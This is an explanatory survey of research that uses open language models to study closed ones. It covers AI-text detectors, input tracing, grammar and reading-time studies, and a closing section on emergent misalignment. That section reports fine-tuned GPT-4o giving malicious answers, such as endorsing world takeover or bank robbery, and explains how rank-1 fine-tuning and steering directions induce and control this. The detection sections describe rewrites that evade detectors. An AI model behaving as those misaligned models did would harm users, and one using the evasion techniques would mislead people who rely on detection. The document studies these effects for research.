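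The simplest such detector averages the log-probabilities, on the theory that models choose likelier words than people do. But the average also depends on the subject, since a contract is more predictable than a poem whoever wrote it. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, correct for this by comparing the passage with the other words that would have fitted in the same places:

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

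Here $\log p(x)$ is the passage's total log-probability under the scoring model. The mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ describe the totals one would get by drawing a token at each position in proportion to the scorer's probabilities, with the preceding text held fixed. If $p_j(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $j$, each position contributes

$$\mu_j = \sum_t p_j(t) \log p_j(t), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \sum_t p_j(t) \left(\log p_j(t)\right)^2 - \mu_j^2$$

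The sum of the $\mu_j$ is $\mu$, and the sum of the $\sigma_j^2$ is $\sigma^2$. All of this takes only one pass through the scoring model.

The three-token vocabulary in the tea example has probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so one position contributes a mean log-probability of −0.714 and a variance of 0.442. If a passage had 20 positions with exactly these probabilities, which is unrealistic, $\mu$ would be −14.28 and $\sigma$ would be 2.97.

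| Passage | Times it uses the likeliest / second / third token | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 / 2 / 0 | −8.98 | 1.78 |
| B | 14 / 5 / 1 | −14.98 | −0.24 |

Passage B uses the tokens about as often as their probabilities suggest, so it scores close to zero. Passage A uses the most likely token more often than its probability suggests, which makes it look machine-written. With 80 tokens in the same proportions, A would score 3.56, because the numerator quadruples while the spread only doubles. This is why longer passages are easier to classify. In the experiments, machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones around 0.

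Bao and colleagues scored the text with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter open model from 2021, and used the related GPT-J to supply the probabilities for the mean and spread. They measured accuracy by AUROC, here the chance that a machine-written passage outscores a human one. On text from three other open models, the stand-ins averaged 0.960, against 0.988 when each model scored its own text. The stand-ins reached 0.962 on ChatGPT's text and 0.906 on GPT-4's. A plain average of GPT-Neo's log-probabilities reached only 0.821 on GPT-4's text, so the correction helped most on the text that was harder to detect.

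### Attempts to bring the scorer closer

Researchers first assumed that the remaining errors came from the mismatch between the open model scoring the text and the closed model that wrote it. Two papers from 2024 tried to reduce this mismatch, one by modifying the open model and the other by replacing it.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (*DALD*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 5,000 replies from the target model, mostly from public chat logs. AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.98 on GPT-4's answers to medical questions and from 0.71 to 0.995 on its news articles. About 2,000 replies were enough for the full benefit. The training helped GPT-Neo much less, with gains of at most 0.01 on text from Claude 3 Opus.

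An open model fine-tuned on one closed model's replies can also work on another's text. A Llama 2 fine-tuned only on GPT-4's replies scored 0.988 on Claude 3 Opus's medical answers, almost as high as one fine-tuned on Claude's own replies (0.994). Zeng and colleagues infer that the closed models write alike. A later method, *kNNProxy* (2026), avoids fine-tuning and instead adjusts the open model's probabilities using examples retrieved from a collection of text.

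*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used closed models as scorers. The mean and spread require the probability of every possible token, but the API returned probabilities only for the passage's own tokens and a few of the most likely alternatives. Glimpse fills in the rest with a smooth curve. For example, suppose that after the word "President" the API returns 37% for "Joe", 24% for "Biden" and 11% for "Donald", which leaves 28% for everything else. If each further token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction has to be about 0.72 for the total to reach 100%, so the next probabilities are 7.9%, 5.7% and so on. The formula uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't matter which tokens they belong to.

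The table shows AUROC on a mixture of news, stories and medical answers.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.781 | 0.812 | 0.684 | 0.746 |
| Phi-2 | 0.763 | 0.574 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.616 | 0.679 |
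| GPT-3.5 (Glimpse) | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 (Glimpse) | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.955 |

GPT-4 was the best scorer of its own text, so matching the scorer to the model that wrote the text does help. But the largest gain over GPT-Neo was on Gemini's text, where GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4. Glimpse is now mostly of historical interest because it needs an API that returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies, which the current closed models don't offer.

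### GPT-5.4 and a half-billion-parameter scorer

To detect text from recent closed models, researchers are again using open models as scorers, and these can be very small. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present NeuroStat, a detector built on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. It keeps the whole sequence of log-probabilities instead of reducing it to one number, so that a small network can look for local patterns, such as a sudden drop where a human sentence begins. It also uses Qwen's internal states, which carry information about style. Li and colleagues trained the detector, including Qwen, on 500 pairs of human texts and their machine-polished versions.

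They tested it on 16,000 human texts, each paired with a rewrite by one of six models. The rewriting instructions covered 36 ways of disguising machine text, including swapping synonyms, translating through several languages and mixing human and machine sentences.

| Source of the rewrite | Caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | AUROC (%) | Weights, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 62.9% | 86.5 | Open |
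| GLM-5.0 | 62.4% | 86.2 | Open |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 58.8% | 84.1 | Closed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 82.7 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 81.3 | Closed |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 79.6 | Closed |

Li and colleagues put the gap between closed and open sources at 3 to 7 points, although MiniMax is only about 2 points below GLM. They attribute the gap to the use of a surrogate, but the comparison can't show that, because Qwen is a stand-in for GLM and Kimi as much as for GPT-5.4, and no model in the test scored its own text. The gap may only mean that GPT-5.4's writing is harder to detect. The results do show that a tiny open model retains a useful signal on text from much larger closed ones.

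Log-probabilities provide only part of that signal. The full NeuroStat detector reached an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 74.6% without the internal states and 74.9% without the log-probabilities.

The detector is also far too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone. If GPT-5.4 wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and disguised them as in this test, NeuroStat at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 51 of them and 45 of the 900 essays by people. Li and colleagues advise against using it as the sole evidence for a punishment.

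### Tracing the inputs that an output used

Open models can also help trace where the content of an output came from. A program that calls a language model usually has a prompt template with slots, which it fills with text such as a user's question or a retrieved document. For security, the program may need to trace which slots the output drew on, for example to stop an untrusted web page from triggering a payment.

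In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) run the recorded prompt and output through an open model and measure how much attention the output's positions give to each slot in the prompt. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the output used the slot. Three other language models labelled the classifier's training examples by reading the texts and voting on whether the output visibly reflected the slot's content.

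The experiment used four open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and smaller ones from the Granite, Gemma and Nemotron families. Xu and colleagues had each model read its own outputs and those of the other three, which they treated as closed. Accuracy is measured in Macro-F1, which weights used and unused slots equally. Labelling every slot as used would score about 47. The models scored 81.1 to 86.7 on their own outputs. Across the twelve pairs of different models, the reading model scored between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the writing model did on the same outputs, and 0.4 points lower on average. All three other models scored higher on Nemotron's outputs than Nemotron did, probably because Nemotron has only four attention layers.

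This seems to contradict *Surrogate Fidelity*, where one model's average attention predicted almost none of another's attributions. But Xu and colleagues keep the attention heads (the separate units that compute attention) apart and learn which of them matter. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered performance by 6.6 to 13.7 points. They also ask a different question. An attribution measures how far a sentence pushed a particular model towards its answer, whereas a reader can often tell from the prompt and output alone that a summary draws on a document.

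None of the twelve pairs includes a real closed model, and none of the writers is large. A frontier model may use its input in subtler ways, for instance by drawing a conclusion that a small reader can't follow. The result also covers only the prompt that Xu and colleagues could see, while a closed product may add hidden instructions.

### Claims about a text and claims about its author

An open model can stand in for a closed one in detection and input tracing because these tasks draw conclusions about text that anyone can read, such as whether a machine wrote a passage or whether a summary used a document. The scores only have to help answer those questions. According to Li and colleagues, the scorer has to measure how well a competent model predicts the words, but it need not reproduce the target's exact distribution.

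Fast-DetectGPT's scoring formula shows why a scorer that only roughly matches the closed model can be enough. A writer who chose words in proportion to the scorer's probabilities would average a score of zero. Human text comes close to zero because language models learn their probabilities from human text. Chat models tend to choose likely words more often, partly because they usually run at a temperature below 1. When Bao and colleagues lowered the temperature of five open models to 0.8, the AUROC of the same stand-ins rose from 0.968 to 0.999. They suspect that assistant training has a similar effect. If so, most chat models differ from people in the same direction, and a scorer can detect the difference without closely resembling any of them.

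A claim about the model that wrote the text needs much more evidence than a claim about the text itself. If Qwen gives a word in GPT-5.4's reply a probability of 1%, the word is unusual in that context, but GPT-5.4 may have been almost certain of it. The same problem affected the attempt to find GPT-3's factual errors by using LLaMA's probabilities as a substitute for GPT-3's own uncertainty.

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that many detectors approximate the same ratio as many membership inference attacks, which try to establish whether a model saw a certain text during training. The ratio is between the text's probability under the model and its probability in the wider population of texts. Even so, an open model can stand in for a closed one only in detection. Qwen's probabilities can help show that a machine wrote an essay, but they can't show that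 GPT-4 was trained on the essay, because Qwen had different training data.

Bao and colleagues suggest identifying the model that wrote a passage by scoring the passage with several candidate models and choosing the best match. This works only for candidates whose probabilities are available.

### Edited text, newer models and unsuitable scorers

Light editing is often enough to make a conclusion about a text wrong. When Bao and colleagues had a small model paraphrase ChatGPT's passages sentence by sentence, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.867. Swapping two neighbouring words in each long sentence instead lowered it to 0.857, which suggests that the score reacts to any awkwardness, not just to the loss of ChatGPT's phrasing.

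Machine-edited human writing is even harder to detect. With the small Qwen model as scorer, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.78 on model-generated text, 0.57 on human text polished by a model and 0.55 on human text rewritten by one. On their disguised rewrites it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It was lowest, at 0.35, when the model had instructions to swap in synonyms that change the statistics of the text. Fast-DetectGPT tended to score these rewrites as more human than the originals. NeuroStat did better but reached only 0.77 on mixtures of human and machine sentences.

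Text from newer target models also tends to be harder to detect. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-Neo's accuracy mostly fell as OpenAI updated its models. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.73 on ChatGPT's news text and 0.60 on GPT-4o's. However, on news text in another of its test sets, the scores were 0.95 for GPT-3.5 and 0.92 for GPT-4o, so the test set-up can matter more than the target model.

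The same trend appears in detectors that don't rely on a stand-in's log-probabilities. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models as classifiers and found Claude Opus 4.7's text the hardest to classify. Average accuracy was 72.8% on its text and 80% on text from the older Llama 3.3 70B. In *SnapJudge* (2026), which covers scientific writing, the detector Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The mismatch between an open scoring model and a closed target therefore can't be the only reason detection is difficult.

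Some scorers work poorly on text from a given source. Bao and colleagues found that scoring with Llama 2-13B detected that model's own news articles with an AUROC of 0.93, while scoring them with GPT-Neo gave 0.70. They suspect that the two models' training data overlapped too little. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports results for plain log-probability scoring that range from 52% on text from Llama 3.2-3B to 93% on text from Llama 3-8B, two models from the same developer.

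A more capable scorer isn't necessarily a better one either. In the Glimpse comparison, Llama 3-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Phi-2 all did worse than GPT-Neo, which is years older. The comparison paired GPT-Neo with GPT-J but used the others alone, so the pairing may explain part of the difference. Anyone with access to a closed model can choose a scorer by having the closed model write a few hundred passages, mixing them with human ones and testing which open model separates the two best. They have to repeat the test when the company updates the closed model.

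## Grammar judgements and reading times in language research

Linguists and psychologists also run text through open models, but they write or choose the sentences themselves. Some test whether a model has learned the grammar of a language, and others test whether people slow down at words to which a model gives a low probability. Both kinds of study need the probability of text that the model did not write, and current closed models don't return it.

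### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pair below comes from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, but the log-probabilities are invented.

| Token | "Every child has studied." | "Every child have studied." |
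|---|---|---|
| Every | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| child | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| has / have | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| studied | −5.0 | −5.5 |
| . | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −18.0 | −22.5 |

The first two words are the same in both sentences, so they cancel out. Most of the difference comes from the verb, and a little from "studied", which is less likely after "have" in this context. The totals differ by 4.5, which makes the grammatical sentence about 90 times as likely, so the model passes. BLiMP, a widely used test, contains 67,000 such pairs in 67 sets (Katz, 2026, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*).

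The same method can test knowledge of the physical world. In the camping example from Michaelov and colleagues, suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to "clothes" as the stuffing for the sweater, 0.2% to "leaves" and 0.01% to "water". It passes, because "leaves" is 20 times as likely as "water". But its written answer would be "clothes", as would that of a model that failed by assigning 0.2% to "water" and 0.01% to "leaves". A list of the 20 most likely tokens might include neither "leaves" nor "water".

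Open models often fail tests of this kind. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", probably because "brake" often appears near "car". Outsiders can't run the same test on the current closed models, so it is unknown whether those models share this weakness.

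### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

With a closed model, the researcher has to ask the question in words, for instance which of two sentences is better English. Hu and Levy tested how much this changes the result by both prompting six models and measuring their log-probabilities directly. Three were open-weight Flan-T5 models from Google, ranging from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, whose API at the time still returned log-probabilities for text supplied by the user.

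The models predicted the last word of 606 short texts, chose between a plausible and an implausible ending in 395 pairs ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), and judged 735 minimal pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For the minimal pairs, Hu and Levy asked about each sentence separately in one experiment and showed both sentences together in another. They used three wordings of the prompt for each task.

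Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction. Every model that did better than chance on the grammar questions was more accurate when given both sentences together. The results of the two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

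Direct measurement isn't always better, though. In a small Chinese test with one of the GPT-3.5 models, asking the model to compare two sentences gave 80% accuracy, while direct measurement gave 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

Even when Hu and Levy asked a model in words, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", instead of relying on its written reply. Some recent OpenAI models still return these probabilities with reasoning off, so researchers could repeat the prompted half of the experiment on them, but not the direct half.

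### Questions are harder for small models

Models do worse when asked for grammar judgements in words than when researchers compare the log-probabilities of sentences, and the size of the gap depends on the size of the model. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the idea of *task demands* from developmental psychology. A child may understand something but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Similarly, a model asked which sentence is grammatical must also interpret the question and match its answer to a number.

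Hu and Frank tested 13 open-weight base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They left out closed models because the experiments required logits. For each model, they converted the accuracy of both methods to log-odds and took the difference, which they call the *demand gap*. For example, a small model that scores 80% when measured directly and 55% when asked would have a gap of 1.19, while a large one that scores 85% and 75% would have a gap of 0.64.

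On grammar, the gap shrank as models grew, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.046). All sizes of Pythia and OLMo scored close to 50% when asked for a grammar judgement, so their gap hardly changed. The pattern was clearer for word prediction. It also appeared on number puzzles, where the harder version was writing an answer and the easier one was choosing from a list. On a fourth task, trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, the effect of size was not significant. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the model's ability showed up earlier in training with the easier method.

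Asking a 7-billion-parameter open model and a frontier closed model the same question about grammar puts the open model at a disadvantage. Michaelov and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate closed models relative to open ones. The trend also suggests that asking a frontier model in words hides relatively little of what it has learned. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from base models of at most 70 billion parameters to much larger ones with assistant training.

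### Does GPT-3 know which sentences are grammatical?

A long dispute about OpenAI's models centres on the choice of method. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two GPT-3 models, which they call davinci2 and davinci3, whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight phenomena such as the order of adjectives and clauses nested inside other clauses. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in total, and gave the same sentences to 80 people.

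The models were right only 57% of the time, and 75% of their answers were "yes". None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, which means it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and more than 80% of the ungrammatical ones. People were far better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences.

The models' answers were also inconsistent: on average, 1.8 of the ten answers to a question differed from the majority. Dentella and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models had not learned the rules. Some of this inconsistency probably comes from sampling, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 82% and samples accordingly will write "no" about 18% of the time.

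Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the test also required the models to know what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities davinci2 and davinci3 gave to each pair. Both models scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except nested clauses, where people also did slightly worse than chance (47%). The differences in surprisal also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

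They also questioned the grammaticality labels. For instance, 43% of the participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the question using the human participants' instructions, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people when scored against the original answer key.

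Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu and colleagues had counted some odd replies as correct, including "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". They don't say how many such replies there were, so it is hard to tell how much this matters for GPT-4's score. Their main objection is that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, they argue, there should be some threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best threshold in Hu and colleagues' data and found that it did hardly better than the original questions:

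| Test | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a sentence is correct | 59% | 56% |
| Apply the best surprisal threshold to single sentences | 60% | 58% |
| Compare the probabilities within each pair | At or near maximum, except on nested clauses | At or near maximum, except on nested clauses |

The results in the last two rows are compatible. Suppose the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in one pair have surprisals of 20 and 24, and those in another pair have surprisals of 40 and 44. The model gets both pairs right, but no single threshold can classify all four sentences correctly, because the grammatical sentence at 40 is less likely than the ungrammatical one at 24.

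### Why a threshold fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this with a simple model of how people produce sentences. A speaker first picks a message $m$ and then puts it into words, making a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If there are $K$ possible mistakes, the probabilities of the correct sentence $s$ and of a version $s'$ with one mistake are roughly

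$$P(s) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m), \qquad P(s') \approx \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,P(m)$$

Dividing one by the other removes the message:

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

If people make a mistake in 1% of sentences and there are ten equally likely mistakes, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as likely as any particular incorrect version, whatever the message is. But one message can be far more than 1,000 times as likely as another. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. If they wrote about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several, the ungrammatical sentence would be about five times as likely as the grammatical one.

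Sentence length causes a similar problem. Long sentences have low probabilities, so any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is more likely than infinitely many longer grammatical ones.

They tested the theory on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, using two open-weight base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3-70B. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, the AUROC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones was never above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

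This answers the threshold objection well. One would expect even a model that has learned the grammar to do poorly on single sentences. That doesn't make the models equivalent to people, who can usually judge a sentence on its own, and Leivada and her co-authors are right that a test on pairs doesn't measure that ability.

### Ungrammatical or just strange?

In their next paper, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) criticize the sentence pairs because most tests include only one kind of fault. If every bad sentence is ungrammatical, higher surprisal will look like a sign of bad grammar, even though other faults might raise it just as much.

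Researchers took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed each ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is less common but fine, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is strange, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. They then measured the surprisal of each version in eight open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The ungrammatical, strange and nonsensical versions all had much higher surprisal than the harmless one. But surprisal did not differ significantly between the ungrammatical and strange versions in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth it was higher for the strange ones. The nonsensical versions had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models.

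A researcher can't tell from a high surprisal what is wrong with a sentence. This weakens the case for using minimal pairs less than the paper's title suggests. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" express different messages, and the theory of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues predicts a large difference in probability between them. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same message, so a difference in their probabilities is much better evidence of grammatical knowledge. It still isn't proof, because a model could have seen "cold water" more often.

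Researchers with access to internals can look for a representation of grammaticality that is separate from probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes experiments with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. To check that the probes don't just detect probability, the researchers train some of them on grammatical sentences that are improbable and ungrammatical ones that are probable. A probe that had learned only probability should then do no better than chance on new sentences, while one that had learned grammaticality should stay about as accurate as before.

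### What this says about GPT-4 and later models

Davinci2 and davinci3 are the most recent closed models whose sentence probabilities these studies measured, so they needed no stand-in. Their results show that a closed model can answer a question about grammar wrongly even when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule.

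The only evidence on GPT-4 in this dispute is its written answers. To answer correctly, a model has to understand the question as well as the sentence, so success is more informative than failure, as long as the model doesn't simply favour one answer. Researchers can also ask for finer distinctions. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) had ChatGPT judge examples of 148 grammatical phenomena in three ways: rating them against a reference sentence, rating them on a seven-point scale, and choosing the better sentence of a pair.

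GPT-4's probabilities very likely favour grammatical sentences, since even GPT-2's do. But assistant training could well have changed the size of the differences in probability and how closely they follow human judgements. None of these studies tested this, and results from Llama 3 can't show whether it happened in GPT-4.

### How surprisal predicts reading times

Reading researchers use language models mainly as tools for studying people. According to *surprisal theory*, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so people should spend longer on words that are hard to predict from the context. Researchers test this by using a model to compute the surprisal of every word in a text and comparing it with how long people took to read that word.

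Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, used two collections of English reading times. In one, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace, which gave about 770,000 usable measurements. In the other, an eye tracker followed ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials, which gave about 195,000. In simplified form, their statistical model is

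$$\log(\text{reading time}) = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{length} + b_2 \cdot \text{position} + b_3 \cdot \text{surprisal}$$

Length is the number of letters in the word, and position is its place in the sentence. The full version also accounts for eye movements and for differences between readers and between words. If $b_3$ were 0.01, a word with a surprisal of 12 would take about 10% longer to read than a similar word with a surprisal of 2.

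To measure how much surprisal helps, researchers fit the formula with and without it and compare the log-likelihoods the two versions give the observed reading times. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. The increase from adding surprisal is the score of the language model that supplied it.

### Larger models fit human readers worse

One study compared 17 open-weight models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two collections of reading times. On both collections, larger models in each family were better at predicting the next word, but steadily worse at predicting how long people would spend on it.

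The errors suggest why larger models predict reading times less well. These models gave lower surprisal to nouns, adjectives and especially names, so the formula predicted shorter reading times for these words than people needed. This was offset by predictions that were too long for words like "would" and "and". A phrase such as "the Peace of Westphalia" may appear thousands of times in a large model's training text, which would bring the surprisal of its last word close to zero, but many readers still slow down at that word. Oh and Schuler conclude that large models have memorised more text than any person could.

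A follow-up study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), attributes the decline mainly to the amount of training data. It compared models of different sizes at different stages of training. Most models as large as current ones predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, then got worse. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, a thousand times as many, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

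This also helps explain why earlier studies, which mostly used smaller or older kinds of model, found instead that better language models fit reading times better. Oh found a tipping point in newly trained small models, beyond which better prediction of text went with a worse fit to human readers. A very small or barely trained model is therefore not ideal either. The amount of training data is also not the only thing that matters. OPT models generally fit better than GPT-2 models of the same size, even though Meta trained OPT on roughly 12 times as much text.

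Lack of access to frontier models matters much less in this research than it usually does. GPT-2 is free and runs on an ordinary computer, and its smallest version predicts human reading times better than its largest. Oh's experiment also required copies of models saved early in training, which companies with closed models don't offer.

Surprisal from any of these models leaves much of human reading unexplained. Oh and Schuler cite studies in which surprisal severely underestimated how much people slow down at *garden-path sentences*, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the reader first settles on the wrong structure. Katz notes that the link between surprisal and reading times is still debated.

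If the trend continues, surprisal from a frontier closed model would fit human reading times even worse than surprisal from OPT-66B. That is a reasonable guess, since frontier models have presumably seen far more text, but the two studies tested no closed models and no models released after 2023. Assistant training could also change the probabilities in ways unrelated to memorised names.

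## Emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o and inside Qwen

In June 2025, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each published a search for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. OpenAI studied GPT-4o and the outside group studied open Qwen models, which gives us a rare chance to compare a mechanism found in a stand-in with one found in a closed model.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

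In February 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some about harming people or taking over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The team named the behaviour *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that it differs from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

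OpenAI later produced an example of emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions many times and had a second language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports the resulting rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Betley and colleagues had chosen the eight questions because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, according to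 *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

On the original data, the open model showed the effect less than a quarter as often as GPT-4o. Size seems to explain part of this difference. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on the same code, and compared each open model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became clearly misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three others did so in one.

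In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned two closed and two very large open models on the same data. The table shows average alignment scores, where higher is better. The last column is the score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the score after fine-tuning on insecure code.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Effect of the flaws |
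|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

By this measure, the largest Qwen model matches GPT-4o well, although neither open model comes near GPT-4.1. The match is imperfect because training on secure code also lowered the Qwen scores but not the GPT scores, and the training methods differed. Still, most research on the mechanism has used much smaller models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-32B as the standard open model for this research.

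### A stronger effect in smaller models

A behaviour that appears in 5% of replies is hard to study. In June 2025 Turner and colleagues made emergent misalignment much more frequent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of insecure code. The OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), summarises their results. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters.

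Turner and colleagues also showed how little of a model has to change. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the smallest possible correction has *rank 1*, which means that it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

A single correction of this kind, in one matrix of the model, was enough to cause emergent misalignment, which made the search for a mechanism much simpler. It also meant that the outsiders were now studying models that were smaller than GPT-4o and trained on different data from the original experiment.

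### How to find and test a direction

Soligo and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Turner's, looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B. They collected replies from a misaligned fine-tuned model, sorted them into misaligned and aligned ones, and averaged the activations for each group at a given layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a *direction*:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{aligned}}$$

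This only shows that the two groups differ. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model is writing. In *steering*, they add a multiple of $d$ to every activation. In *ablation*, they remove whatever part of the activation lies along $d$. If $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, the two operations are

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \hat{d}, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

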